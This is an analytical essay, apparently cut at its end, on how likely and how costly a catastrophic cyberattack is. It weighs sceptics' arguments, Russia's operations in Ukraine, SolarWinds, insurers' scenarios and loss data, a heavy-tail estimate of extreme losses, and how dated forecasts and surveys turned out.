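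The Schweinfurt raids aren't an ideal example for Stone, because they killed 479 people and so easily meet Rid's test of potential lethality. He needed a bloodless attack that everyone would still call war. He also claims less than his title suggests. He opens by saying that cyber war will take place, then adds "Well perhaps not", because he only wants to show that it could.

Whether a cyberattack counts as war matters to lawyers, and to insurers whose policies exclude war, but it is little help to a forecaster. Stuxnet wrecked the same centrifuges whether we call it sabotage or war. If hackers cut off the heating in a northern city in January and people froze to death, the attack could meet even Rid's definition of war.

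### What an attacker would gain

In *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), the political scientist Erik Gartzke argues that the ability to do harm is a poor predictor of who will do it. He gives the example of motorists waiting at a crossing, who could kill several pedestrians by pressing the accelerator but almost never do. States attack to get something they want, and he thinks cyberattacks are a bad way to get it.

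Cyberattacks make poor threats. If a foreign government told Washington that it could switch off America's mobile phones, Washington would suspect a bluff. The foreign government could prove its claim by showing how the attack works, but then American engineers would fix the vulnerability. Stealth aircraft don't have this problem, since an enemy who knows about them still can't easily detect them.

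The damage from cyberattacks is also usually temporary. Gartzke imagines a Pearl Harbor attack in which Japan's bombs could only disable ships for days or weeks. Japan would have faced a furious United States whose fleet would soon be back in service, so the attack would have been worth making only if an invasion followed. He concludes that cyberattacks will mostly accompany ordinary military force, and that strong states will find them most useful against weaker ones. He writes that there will be no cyber Pearl Harbor, "except possibly" if a foreign power decides it can take on the American military directly.

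That exception is bigger than it may have seemed in 2013. A war over Taiwan would involve a power that had made roughly that decision, and Volt Typhoon's long presence in American networks looks like preparation for such a war. Gartzke and the more careful of those who warn about cyberattacks don't really disagree about this scenario.

*Bye bye, cyber Pearl Harbor* (Kallberg, 2021) adds that an enemy who found a flaw big enough to cripple the United States would save it, because it would work only once. Kallberg also doubts that the flaw would stay secret for long, since some vandal would probably find it too and use it immediately. If enemies do save such flaws, an attack in a calm year is unlikely, but a run of calm years is also weaker evidence of safety, because an enemy with such a flaw could be waiting.

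Lucas Kello criticizes the framework itself. According to *Correspondence*, a later exchange in the journal International Security, he thinks analysts who ask only whether cyberattacks can achieve what war does miss a growing range of harms between war and peace. NotPetya is a good example. Russia had little to gain from crippling a Danish shipping company or an American drug maker, but its program hit them anyway. MyDoom cost even more, and no state is known to have been behind it. Gartzke's logic is a reason to think deliberate catastrophes are less likely, but not those caused by attacks that get out of control.

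### Damage that can be undone

Johansmeyer (2024) argues in *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes* that the "reversibility" of cyber damage has put something like an upper limit on financial losses from cyberattacks. Engineers can often restore a computer system from a few central places, and the blackout caused by a cyberattack in Ukraine in 2015 was over within hours. Hurricane Ida left 1.1 million people in Louisiana without power for more than a week in 2021, because crews had to replace more than 22,000 poles and 5,261 transformers that the storm had destroyed.

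The mechanism is real, but it depends on conditions that an attacker can remove. Someone must have a clean copy of what was lost. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in about ten days after NotPetya. According to Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in Wired, it could do so only because a power cut in Ghana had taken one crucial server offline before the malware reached it. The equipment also has to survive. Backups couldn't restore the centrifuges that Stuxnet destroyed, and a large grid transformer can take more than a year to replace. Some losses, such as the secrecy of stolen information, are permanent however good the backups are.

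Reversibility therefore explains why most attacks so far have been cheap compared with hurricanes. It doesn't justify the "always" in Johansmeyer's title.

### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in early 2022 came close to a proper test of the sceptics' view. Russia was a major cyber power that had been hacking Ukraine for years, and people said in advance what they expected. *Putin's invasion of Ukraine didn't rely on cyberwarfare. Here's why* (Lonergan, Lonergan and colleagues, 2022) quotes a headline that said the invasion could "redefine cyberwarfare". It also quotes Jason Healey, a former White House official, who thought that for the first time a state with real capabilities would "put it all on the line". According to *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion* (Kostyuk and Gartzke, 2022), others had expected hacking to replace an invasion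 altogether. Few of these predictions came with probabilities, but the invasion gave them an obvious date.

The biggest attack came on 24 February, about an hour before Russian troops invaded. Hackers wiped the software of modems on a satellite network run by Viasat, an American company whose customers included the Ukrainian military. They knocked out thousands of terminals in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and operators lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines, according to EWDN's *Why Russia's giant cyber attack on Ukraine … had relatively little impact*. The security entrepreneur Dmitri Alperovitch called the attack perhaps the biggest cyber event ever seen in war. He said it stopped the Ukrainian military from communicating in the first days, though Cybersecurity Dive reports that Russia's gain was short-lived.

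Russia also attacked government websites, energy and telephone companies, banks and the media. *Cyber War and Ukraine*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that Russia had used its full range of methods and failed, and that even the Viasat attack brought no military advantage. By the end of the year Bateman (2022), in *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, had also found little military impact.

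Some observers think this verdict misses how hard Russia tried. An essay in the magazine Majalla called the belief that the campaign was minimal "a dangerous misdiagnosis" and argued that Russia had coordinated its attacks to give its forces an early advantage. The essay is probably right about how hard Russia tried, but the predictions were mostly about what the attacks would achieve.

More than a year and a half into the war, experts had not agreed on why Russia's cyberattacks had so little effect, according to CNA (2023), an American research organisation. One explanation is that Russia's hackers had too little time to prepare. The security specialist Marina Krotofil said in Tech Monitor that they would have had to start about a year ahead, but Putin told even his inner circle only about two months before the invasion. She suspects that they could hit Viasat because they were already inside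 its systems. Another explanation is that Ukraine was well defended. It began preparing in autumn 2021, with help from Western governments and from companies such as Microsoft and Google, according to Insurance Journal's *Russian Cyberwar Against Ukraine Stumbles, Just Like Conventional One* (2023). Sceptics prefer a third explanation, that cyberattacks aren't much use in a war.

Only the sceptics' explanation would apply to every future conflict. If Russia's hackers lacked time, an attacker who plans for years may do much more damage, and so may one who attacks a less prepared country if defence made the difference. The later evidence is mixed. From October 2022 Russia used missiles and drones to cut off Ukraine's electricity on a far larger scale than its hackers ever had, which suggests that a state at war has better tools than hacking. But in December 2023 hackers wiped much of the network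 of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and cut off about 24 million customers, some of them for days. Ukraine's security service said the hackers had been in the network since at least May, which fits Krotofil's view that a big attack takes months of preparation.

Gartzke's forecast held up better than Healey's. A strong state used cyberattacks against a weaker one, alongside its troops, much as Gartzke had expected. If anything, he overestimated how much cyberattacks could achieve, because they achieved little even with an army ready to exploit them.

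### The election of 2016 and SolarWinds

In 2016 Russian military intelligence stole emails from the Democratic National Committee and from Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, and published many of them through WikiLeaks. Meanwhile, employees of a company in St Petersburg posed as Americans on social media. These were the two Russian operations that most alarmed Americans in this period, and neither resembled Pearl Harbor. They caused no blackouts, and investigators found no sign that anyone had changed a vote count.

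In 2020 hackers hid code in an update to Orion, a SolarWinds program that many organisations use to manage their networks. American officials blamed the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. According to WHYY's *A 'worst nightmare' cyberattack*, as many as 18,000 customers downloaded the update, but the company's chief executive told NPR that far fewer were affected. The victims included the Energy Department, which oversees the agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons. SecurityInfoWatch reported that many in the field were calling the breach "America's IT Pearl Harbor". Lawson and Valeriano (2020) disagreed in *The Russian 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' That Wasn't*. They compared the breach with Panetta's description of a cyber Pearl Harbor and remarked that such an event "would be tough to miss".

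The sceptics loosely foresaw these operations. Rid had named espionage and subversion as two of the three real threats, and those words describe SolarWinds and the election operation quite well. Gartzke thought that espionage was the most convincing way for the internet to change political conflict, and that the exposure of secrets might be its most dramatic effect. But he expected activists, not foreign spies, to expose the secrets, and he hoped that fewer secrets would mean fewer wars. In 2016 spies stole the secrets and activists published them, and the aim was to damage a candidate.

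The sceptics don't deserve much more credit than that. Neither man predicted an attack on an election or a poisoned update from a trusted supplier, let alone when one would happen. Spying over the internet was already in the news every day when Gartzke wrote, and the other side hadn't ignored it either. Lawson notes that foreign espionage was the main worry about computer security in the 1980s, and that official documents from about 2009 listed the theft of government secrets among the chief threats. Plenty of officials had worried about something like SolarWinds, even though it wasn't part of the Pearl Harbor story.

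SolarWinds also supports one of the better replies from those who warn of catastrophic attacks. Schneier (2020), in *Russia's SolarWinds Attack*, agreed that the operation was espionage, but pointed out that spies and attackers break in the same way, so the difference is "only a few keystrokes". The NotPetya attackers, for example, also got in through a tampered update, to a Ukrainian accounting program, but destroyed data instead of copying it. With SolarWinds, the Russians could presumably have wiped a great many computers but chose not to. Physical destruction is harder, as the failed attempt to damage Kyiv's grid in 2016 showed, so access to an office network is still far from enough to destroy a power station.

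### A poor record is not a ceiling

The sceptics have been right for 35 years about one scenario, a true cyber Pearl Harbor. That should lower anyone's estimate of how often such attacks happen, but 35 years without one is still just about consistent with a chance of 8% a year, which would mean a 57% chance of at least one in the next decade. The case for a figure well below 8% has to rest on arguments about motive and recovery, and those arguments do not rule out a war between great powers, malware that escapes its makers, or damage to equipment that nobody can quickly replace.

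The record is even less useful for estimating how large a future loss could be. When Smith published his article in the autumn of 1998, no computer virus had done tens of billions of dollars of damage, and he had sensible technical reasons to think that viruses were mostly a nuisance. Less than six years later, MyDoom did $38 billion of damage.

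## The case that the worst losses have not yet been seen

Insurers learned how misleading a short record can be when Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in August 1992. It cost them about $15 billion, nearly four times as much as any earlier hurricane, and eleven insurers went out of business. Many had based their prices on claims from the previous few decades, when few strong storms had hit the state's crowded coast. Insurers now rely on models that simulate thousands of possible storms, and some want to model cyberattacks the same way.

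In *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*, Eling concludes that past events alone can hardly show how large an extreme loss might be, because attackers keep changing their tools and victims often hide their losses. Many organisations also depend on the same software or cloud provider, so one flaw can hit thousands of them at once. Inga Beale, then chief executive of Lloyd's, said it was hard to understand how cyber losses "will accumulate in a big event", according to Insurance Journal's *Major Cyber Attack Could Cost Global Economy $53 Billion* (2017). Unlike a hurricane, a piece of malware can cause losses on different continents on the same day.

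### The Lloyd's scenarios

*Business Blackout* (2015), written by University of Cambridge researchers for Lloyd's, describes a hypothetical attack in which a group pays hackers to plant malware in power stations in the north-eastern United States. One day in July, the malware wrecks 50 generators, and 93 million people lose power. Some areas regain power within 24 hours, the figure summaries tend to repeat, but parts of New York City go without it for up to two weeks.

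In the mildest version, about $61 billion of the $243 billion cost is sales that businesses lose directly because of the blackout. The rest comes from a model of how far American output would stay below its expected path over five years. The middle version costs $544 billion. The most extreme, in which 100 generators are wrecked and restoring 90% of the power takes four weeks, costs $1,024 billion. The cost of the 2003 blackout, scaled up for the scenario's larger population and longer outage, comes to perhaps $14 billion to $35 billion at 2003 prices, so even the $61 billion looks high.

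Lloyd's called the scenario improbable but put events of this class "well within" the one-in-200-year standard for what insurers must be able to survive, which implies a chance of at least 0.5% a year. At exactly 0.5%, there would have been a 95% chance of no such event in the 11 years since, so the absence of one is almost no evidence against the estimate.

Two years later, Lloyd's *Counting the cost* (Maynard, 2017) described a scenario in which environmental activists slip a flaw into software that many cloud companies use, and a year later the systems of those companies' customers all crash. The modelling firm Cyence estimated that, across the United States, Canada, Britain and the rest of Europe, an outage of 12 to 18 hours would cost $4.6 billion and one of two and a half to three days would cost $53 billion on average. The 95% range for the longer outage is wide, from about $16 billion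 to $121 billion, because the loss depends heavily on which companies lose service and how well they manage without it.

Other modellers got much smaller figures for a cloud failure. *Failure of a top cloud service provider could cost US economy*, from Lloyd's with figures by the modelling firm AIR Worldwide, put the US loss at $15 billion. Eling and two colleagues put it at $0.54 billion to $1.26 billion, because they expected a fairly quick recovery. The modelled outages differ, but the Lloyd's figure is still about 12 times the top of Eling's range.

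On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's Virginia data centres disrupted thousands of companies for about 15 hours, which partly tested the 2017 model. The analytics firm CyberCube estimated that insurers would pay between $38 million and $581 million. In Maynard's scenario, an outage of similar length costs insurers about $620 million, with a range from $259 million to $1.34 billion. The model's estimate was somewhat high, but it assumed that several cloud companies would fail at once. No outage has yet tested its estimate for a three-day outage.

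The largest estimate is from Lloyd's (2023), which modelled an attack on a major payments system and put the cost to the world economy at $3.5 trillion over five years. This figure assumes the attack happens and averages three versions of it, weighted by probability. The mildest version would cost $2.2 trillion and has a probability of 3.32%. The next has a probability of 0.50%, and the worst would cost $16 trillion and has a probability of 0.12%. Once the likely outcome of no attack is included, the expected loss falls to $140 billion.

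This scenario is nearly a forecast, but its deadline is unclear. Lloyd's says the probabilities are for the next five years, but describes 3.32% as a one-in-30-year event, which would make it a yearly figure. The chance of such an attack by October 2028 is about 18% if the probabilities are yearly, or about 4% if they cover all five years.

Both readings look high compared with actual losses. The cyber catastrophes on Johansmeyer's list caused losses averaging about $13 billion a year, for all kinds of events combined. An expected loss of $140 billion a year from one kind of attack would be more than ten times that. Spread over five years, $140 billion would be $28 billion a year, still about double. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, because Lloyd's includes lost growth throughout the economy and the estimates on the list probably don't. Even so, the expected loss is surprisingly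 large for a single scenario.

### Twenty-seven years of losses

Johansmeyer doubts such extreme estimates because their makers had so little data to extrapolate from. He tried to supply that data with his own list of 24 events. He started with 16 events from earlier work and searched the internet for more, until new sources stopped adding events or different estimates. He found 93 estimates from 20 sources. Where estimates disagreed, he chose one, and he then converted every figure to 2025 prices.

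These are the ten largest, in billions of dollars. The estimates and the chosen figure are in the prices of the time.

| Event | Year | Estimates found | Chosen | In 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoBig | 2003 | 30–37.1 | 37 | 73 |
| MyDoom | 2004 | 4–38.5 | 38 | 72.8 |
| Klez | 2001 | 9–19.8 | 18.9 | 39.6 |
| ILOVEYOU | 2000 | 7.7–15 | 15 | 32.3 |
| Yaha | 2003 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 21.7 |
| Swen | 2003 | 9.2–10.4 | 9.2 | 18.1 |
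| Mimail | 2003 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 17.5 |
| Storm Worm | 2007 | 10 | 10 | 17.5 |
| Conficker | 2008 | 9–9.1 | 9.1 | 15.9 |
| NotPetya | 2017 | 3–57 | 10 | 13 |

Few of these resemble the attacks that officials had warned about. A former computing student in Manila wrote ILOVEYOU, which arrived as an email disguised as a love letter. Yaha came out of a feud between Indian and Pakistani hackers. NotPetya is the only one of the ten that governments have blamed on another state's armed forces.

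All 24 events add up to about $356 billion, only a little more than the $320 billion that natural disasters cost in 2024 alone. About 93% of that total dates from before 2009, as do nine of the ten largest events. If large events had been equally likely in every year from 1998 to 2024, the chance of at most one of the ten falling in the last 16 years would be about one in 500. The true chance is slightly higher because 2009 was picked as the dividing line with hindsight, but luck is still a poor explanation for the pattern.

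Johansmeyer suggests that computer security matured. Most of the early events were worms that spread by email or directly between unprotected PCs. In August 2004 Microsoft released an update to Windows XP that switched on its firewall by default. Automatic updates and spam filters became common too. Criminals found they could make more money from infections that nobody noticed. In an earlier article, Johansmeyer told readers who were waiting for the "big one" that it had probably already happened.

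Insurers can accept this account of the worms and still reject his conclusion. Better spam filters don't stop a cloud provider from failing, and companies depend on those providers far more than they did in 2004. The record since 2009 shows that disastrous worms have nearly disappeared, but it is much weaker evidence about disastrous cloud failures, which have had little time to happen.

### How reliable the list is

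Eight of Johansmeyer's 20 sources are popular "worst viruses ever" articles, which often copy one another. The three largest losses all depend on mi2g, a British security firm that published damage estimates in the early 2000s without explaining how it calculated them. For Klez, some sources gave about $9 billion and others about $19 billion, and Johansmeyer chose the higher figure because it was mi2g's. He acknowledges that critics at the time accused mi2g of spreading fear, but thinks its estimates look modest by today's standards. He also writes that mi2g is the sole source for eight events, although his final table shows only six events with a single source.

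Some smaller entries are little better than guesses. For the Chernobyl virus of 1998, he found only a range from $250 million to "several billion". He chose $1 billion and called the process "loosely ring-fenced guesswork".

Johansmeyer examined recent events much more strictly than early ones. In 2023 criminals stole data from thousands of organisations through a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program. Two published estimates of the loss, $9.9 billion and $15.8 billion, came from multiplying the number of stolen records by $165. He pointed out that a loss that size would have cost one small reinsurer nearly 80% of a year's premiums, and nobody had noticed such a loss. He then asked several insurers, who all thought the total was below $1 billion, so he used $1 billion. That was sensible, but nobody can now do the same for SoBig or Klez. If a similar check would have cut the early estimates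 as sharply, much of the decline after 2008 would disappear.

The list also includes an event that wasn't an attack. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Johansmeyer, in *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, includes it because he is interested in economic effects, whatever the cause. That makes sense for estimating how much damage shared software can do, but a base rate for attacks should leave it out, which reduces the list to 23.

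Johansmeyer's figure for CrowdStrike is more questionable. The analytics firm Parametrix estimated losses of $5.4 billion for large American companies alone, while Cyence estimated $1.7 billion. Johansmeyer chose the lower figure partly because insurers told him that losses had not been far above what they covered, which is a good reason. He also argued that $5.4 billion would make CrowdStrike costlier than WannaCry, but we can't reject an estimate for exceeding past losses when we are trying to find out whether losses can exceed them. Delta Air Lines said that it alone had lost about $500 million.

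The record of losses since 2009 depends heavily on which estimate is used for NotPetya. Jonathan Welburn and Aaron Strong of RAND, a research organisation, put its losses at between $3 billion and $57 billion. The White House put them at $10 billion. Another of the five estimates, $8 billion, was an off-the-cuff remark by Johansmeyer himself at an insurance workshop. He set the RAND figures aside as outliers, which left a range of $8 billion to $10 billion, and chose the White House's figure. At $57 billion, NotPetya would have cost about $74 billion in 2025 prices, slightly more than SoBig, making it the costliest cyberattack on record. At $3 billion, it would have cost about $4 billion in 2025 prices, and no attack since 2009 would have cost more than $10 billion.

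Both sides have a financial interest in the answer. Lloyd's handles over a fifth of the world's cyber-insurance premiums, and frightening scenarios help to sell policies. Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker, says in *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* that exaggerated fears keep investors' money out of cyber insurance. These interests don't make either side's figures wrong, but they are a reason to check the high and low estimates with equal care.

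### The losses of 2025 and the deaths in hospitals

Johansmeyer's rule excludes attacks on a single victim, so it leaves out the biggest losses of 2025. In February hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. At the end of August an attack forced the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover to stop production for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit body that grades such events, estimated the cost to Britain at £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) and counted more than 5,000 affected organisations, many of them suppliers that lost orders.

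Johansmeyer names Jaguar Land Rover as an example of a large single loss that doesn't belong on his list. Yet he includes two attacks from 2024 that each hit one company, the payment processor Change Healthcare and the car-dealer software firm CDK, because their customers suffered too. Those customers lost a service they were using, while the carmaker's suppliers lost a buyer, but that difference matters little to a supplier that has to lay off workers. The list's figure of $1.6 billion for Change Healthcare is probably too low. It is the top of an April 2024 forecast of what the attack would cost the company's owner, UnitedHealth, which later put its own costs for the year at about $3.1 billion.

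Anyone who extends the list to 2026 will have to decide, as with CrowdStrike, whether to count outages that attacks did not cause. Most of the company outages in November 2026 apparently came from hurried repairs. They would count under Johansmeyer's rule if they cost enough, but not in a base rate for attacks.

Financial loss is also a poor measure of the harm from attacks on hospitals. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, which analyses blood samples for several London hospitals, and the hospitals had to postpone thousands of appointments and operations. A year later King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. The trust's investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack.

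It is less clear whether other attacks caused deaths. In September 2020 ransomware disabled the computers at Düsseldorf's university hospital, and a woman died after her ambulance had to take her to a hospital in another city instead. German prosecutors investigated a possible negligent homicide but concluded that she would probably have died anyway. A study of WannaCry's effect on English hospitals found thousands of cancelled appointments but no rise in deaths.

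Investigators who look at one patient at a time will miss deaths that show up only in statistics. The health economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay compared American hospitals under ransomware attack with similar hospitals that were not. They estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, from 2016 to 2021. The true total is presumably higher, because the data did not include younger patients. These deaths were spread over many attacks, so no single attack came close to the mass casualties that Panetta described. But an attack that disabled many hospitals in one region at once could kill far more people, since ambulances would have nowhere else to go.

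### Estimating losses larger than any on record

A standard formula for heavy tails lets us estimate how often losses would exceed a size that no past event has reached:

P(loss above x) = (u/x)^a

The formula gives the share of losses above a threshold u that are also above a larger value x, where a is the tail exponent.

The ten events in the table can serve as an example, with a threshold of $10 billion in 2025 dollars. What follows is an illustration and not a published estimate. The usual way to find a has three steps:

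1. Divide each loss by the threshold and take the natural logarithm. SoBig gives ln(73/10) = 1.99, and NotPetya gives ln(13/10) = 0.26.
2. Average the ten results, which gives 0.97.
3. Divide 1 by that average, which gives a = 1.03.

The share of such events that would pass $100 billion is then (10/100)^1.03 = 0.094, or about one in eleven. Ten events in the 27 years from 1998 to 2024 make 0.37 a year, and 0.37 × 0.094 gives a chance of about 3.5% a year. Since 2009 there has been only one event in 16 years, which lowers the chance to about 0.6%. The same calculation works for other sizes of loss:

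| Loss above | Share of events over $10 billion | Chance per year, 1998–2024 rate | Chance per year, 2009–2024 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $73 billion (SoBig) | 13% | 4.8% | 0.8% |
| $100 billion | 9.4% | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| $243 billion | 3.8% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| $1 trillion | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.06% |
| $2.2 trillion | 0.4% | 0.15% | 0.02% |

The formula supports the insurers' main point. Even if one in eleven large events costs more than $100 billion, there is a 37% chance that none of the first ten will. So the fact that no cyberattack has yet cost $100 billion is weak evidence that none can.

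Averages are just as misleading. The ten events cost $32 billion each on average, but with an exponent of 1.03 the formula gives a long-run average of roughly $380 billion, because it includes rare losses far larger than any on the list. An exponent of 1.5 would give $30 billion. If the exponent is 1 or less, the average keeps rising without limit as the record grows. The world economy is finite, so the formula must fail above some size of loss, but nobody knows what that size is.

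Ten events are too few to estimate the exponent precisely. Its 95% range runs from about 0.5 to 1.75, which puts the yearly chance of a loss above $100 billion between 12% and 0.7%, even at the higher rate of events. Raising the threshold to $15 billion excludes NotPetya and lowers the chance from 3.5% to 1.8%. The quality of the early estimates may matter more than the small sample or the threshold. If the true losses before 2005 were half the listed amounts, the chance drops to 0.8%.

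Studies with far more data also find heavy tails. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues, 2022) analysed 4,667 losses from 2008 to 2020, using a database that covers mostly American organisations. The median loss was $108,000, but the mean was $16.8 million, about 160 times as much. The costliest 0.5% of losses came to about as much as all the others together. The paper also cites earlier statistical work finding that the average loss for some kinds of event may be infinite, which means an exponent of 1 or less.

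They report that about 1.4% of the losses exceeded $100 million and 0.17% exceeded $1 billion. A tenfold increase in size therefore made losses about eight times rarer, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.9, close to the 1.03 for the ten catastrophes. The comparison is rough because these are mostly the losses of single organisations and only about eight of them exceeded $1 billion.

Heavy tails don't always follow this formula. In 2016 Benjamin Edwards, Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest found that the sizes of American data breaches fitted a log-normal curve, which also has a heavy tail but makes the most extreme events rarer. However, they measured size by the number of records stolen, and Shevchenko and colleagues found no clear relationship between that number and the cost.

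Used with caution, the calculation helps us judge the Lloyd's scenarios. The formula puts the annual chance of a loss of $243 billion or more at 0.2% to 1.4%, a range that includes the one-in-200 (0.5%) standard of 2015. It puts the annual chance of a loss above $2.2 trillion at no more than 0.15%, while the 2023 scenario implies 0.8% or 3.9%, depending on how we read its deadline. The scenario's figure is at least five times as high, even though the formula already makes extreme losses fairly common and the scenario covers only one kind of attack. The record of past losses gives no reason to think payments systems are unusually fragile, though Lloyd's may have other good reasons to think so.

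For the next few years, the rate since 2009 is the better starting point, because the worms that dominate the older record have mostly disappeared. But one event is too few to estimate a rate reliably, and companies now share more software and cloud services, so a chance of about 1% a year for a loss above $100 billion seems more reasonable than 0.6%. The chance of a loss larger than SoBig's in the next ten years is about 8% at the recent rate and 38% at the rate for the whole period.

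## How forecasts with dates and probabilities turned out

Checking an estimate such as a 1% chance per year of a $100 billion loss would take decades. But many people have made cyberattack forecasts whose deadlines have already passed. Some answered surveys that asked only whether they expected an attack, and others gave probabilities on forecasting platforms.

### The Pew canvass of 2014

Pew Research Center's *Cyber Attacks Likely to Increase* (2014) reports the largest of these surveys, which asked whether a major cyberattack would do "widespread harm" to a country's security and defences by 2025. To count, an attack had to cause "significant loss of life" or losses "at the levels of tens of billions of dollars". Of the 1,642 people who answered, 61% said yes and 39% said no.

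Those who said yes argued that essential services depended on connected systems and that designers rarely put security first. Many thought Stuxnet had already shown what was possible. Those who said no expected security to keep improving and fear of retaliation to restrain governments. Some pointed out that attackers often prefer to do little damage, because a big attack would prompt someone to fix the vulnerability they were using. Others blamed the alarm on people who profit from it.

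Jeremy Epstein, a computer scientist at SRI International, made one of the better predictions. He expected billions of dollars of damage to manufacturers or utilities, but thought it would build up slowly enough that everyone would accept it as another cost. Ransomware did something close to this over the next decade, though Pew had asked about a single major attack.

On a strict reading of Pew's question, a single attack had to kill many people or cost at least $20 billion, and also weaken a country's ability to defend itself. No known attack did so between the canvass and the end of 2025. On a loose reading, NotPetya counts. It hit Ukraine's banks and ministries while the country was fighting Russian-backed forces, and the usual estimate of its cost, $10 billion, is borderline for "tens of billions". However, the largest losses that companies disclosed fell on foreign firms such as Maersk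 and did not weaken Ukraine's defences. The strict reading fits Pew's wording better, and on that reading the majority was wrong.

The 61% is also a share of respondents, and the average probability across all of them could have been much lower or higher. If everyone who said yes put the chance just above 50% and everyone who said no put it at zero, the average would be about 31%. If the first group had been certain and the second had put the chance just below 50%, the average would be about 81%. Pew would have reported 61% in both cases. Some of the people who said yes were barely predicting such harm. Dave Kissoondoyal, the head of KMP Global, voted yes but wrote that he "would not say" a major attack would have caused it, only that "the risks will be there".

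The respondents were also self-selected. Pew Research Center invited more than 12,000 people, so fewer than 14% of them answered this question, and the most worried may have been the most likely to reply.

The majority had a reasonable argument about financial losses. Two attacks on Johansmeyer's list, SoBig and MyDoom, cost more than $20 billion each in the 16 years before 2014. At that rate, the chance of another attack that costly in the next 11 years was about 75%. But neither worm weakened any country's defences, and MyDoom, the more recent, was ten years old by the time of the canvass.

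### Surveys of the security industry

In January 2023, the World Economic Forum's *Geopolitical Instability Raises Threat of 'Catastrophic Cyberattack in Next Two Years'* reported that 93% of cybersecurity experts and 86% of business leaders thought a "far-reaching, catastrophic cyber event" was likely within two years. The findings came from surveys, workshops and interviews with more than 300 people.

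"Likely" overstates what respondents said, because the percentages combine "moderately likely" and "very likely" answers, according to Tenable's *World Economic Forum Names Cybercrime and Cyber Insecurity*. Someone who puts the chance at one in three might well answer "moderately likely". The World Economic Forum (2023) itself summarized the answers more loosely, writing that 91% of respondents thought such an event "at least somewhat likely".

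The question was about a catastrophic event caused by geopolitical instability, and in the everyday sense of "catastrophic", none happened in the next two years. Johansmeyer's list includes three attacks from that period (MOVEit, Change Healthcare and CDK), but criminals carried them out for money. The CrowdStrike failure was more widespread than any of them, but it was an accident. The best candidate is the December 2023 attack on the Ukrainian mobile operator Kyivstar, which came out of a war. Most customers had service again within days, though, and few people outside Ukraine noticed.

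Black Hat, a yearly security conference, asked its attendees whether a milder event, a "successful cyber attack on US critical infrastructure", would occur in the next two years. In *Portrait of an Imminent Cyberthreat* (2017), 60% of 580 respondents agreed that it would. Only 20% agreed strongly, and 30% were neutral. The share who expected an attack rose to 69% in 2018, 77% in 2019 and 87% in 2020, according to *Cyber Threats in Turbulent Times* (2020), which had 273 respondents.

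All four surveys were right if we define a successful attack broadly. Ransomware crippled many of Atlanta's city services in March 2018. In February 2020 the US government's cybersecurity agency reported that ransomware had led a natural gas facility to shut down for about two days. In 2021 attackers hit Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the East Coast's fuel, and the meatpacker JBS. Communications of the ACM counts both 2021 attacks as successful attacks on critical infrastructure.

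But Black Hat didn't define "successful", and an attack that fits such broad wording happens in almost any two-year period. The rise from 60% to 87% is therefore better evidence of the profession's mood than of its foresight. In 2017 Black Hat found the result surprising, because so few attacks had affected American infrastructure until then.

In the same survey, two-thirds of the respondents in 2017 thought it likely that their own organisation would have to respond to a major breach within 12 months. This was a better question because each respondent could have said a year later whether it had happened. Their answers would have shown how well calibrated security professionals are about the systems they know best.

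### A tournament with one yes

Forecasting platforms avoid most of these problems because they ask for a probability and publish resolution criteria. *Findings From the White Hat Cyber Forecasting Tournament* (Brooks, Rosenzweig and Beck, 2023) describes 43 cybersecurity questions that ran on Metaculus until June 2023. Of the 31 yes-or-no questions with a definite answer, 30 resolved to no. For example, nobody hacked the men's football World Cup, and Russia didn't cut the Kerch Strait cable. The only yes was on whether the United States would accuse Russia of a disinformation campaign aimed at the 2022 midterm elections, and disinformation isn't usually considered a cyberattack.

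The crowd was on the right side of 50% for 28 of the 31 questions. Only one of the 31 events happened, so at least two of the three misses must have been events that forecasters thought more likely than not but that did not happen.

The tournament used a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score, and higher was better:

score = 1 + log₂(p)

Here p is the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 50% scores 0, and a correct forecast made with certainty scores 1. The crowd forecast averaged 0.43, compared with 0.29 on Metaculus questions in general. A version of the crowd forecast that gave more weight to forecasters with good records averaged 0.64.

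Those scores are less impressive when compared with giving the same answer to every question. Answering 10% to all 31 questions would have produced an average score of 0.75, and answering 20% would have produced 0.61. The comparison is slightly rough because the published averages include one further question of a different type. It is also somewhat unfair, because nobody knew beforehand that only one answer would be yes. Still, it shows that the crowd lost most of its points by giving too much probability to events that didn't happen. Brooks and colleagues also concluded that major cyber events seem to be rarer than the attention they get suggests.

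Six of the 43 forecasting questions had no clear answer, in several cases because a company had stopped publishing the statistic needed to settle them.

### Ten questions that ended in no

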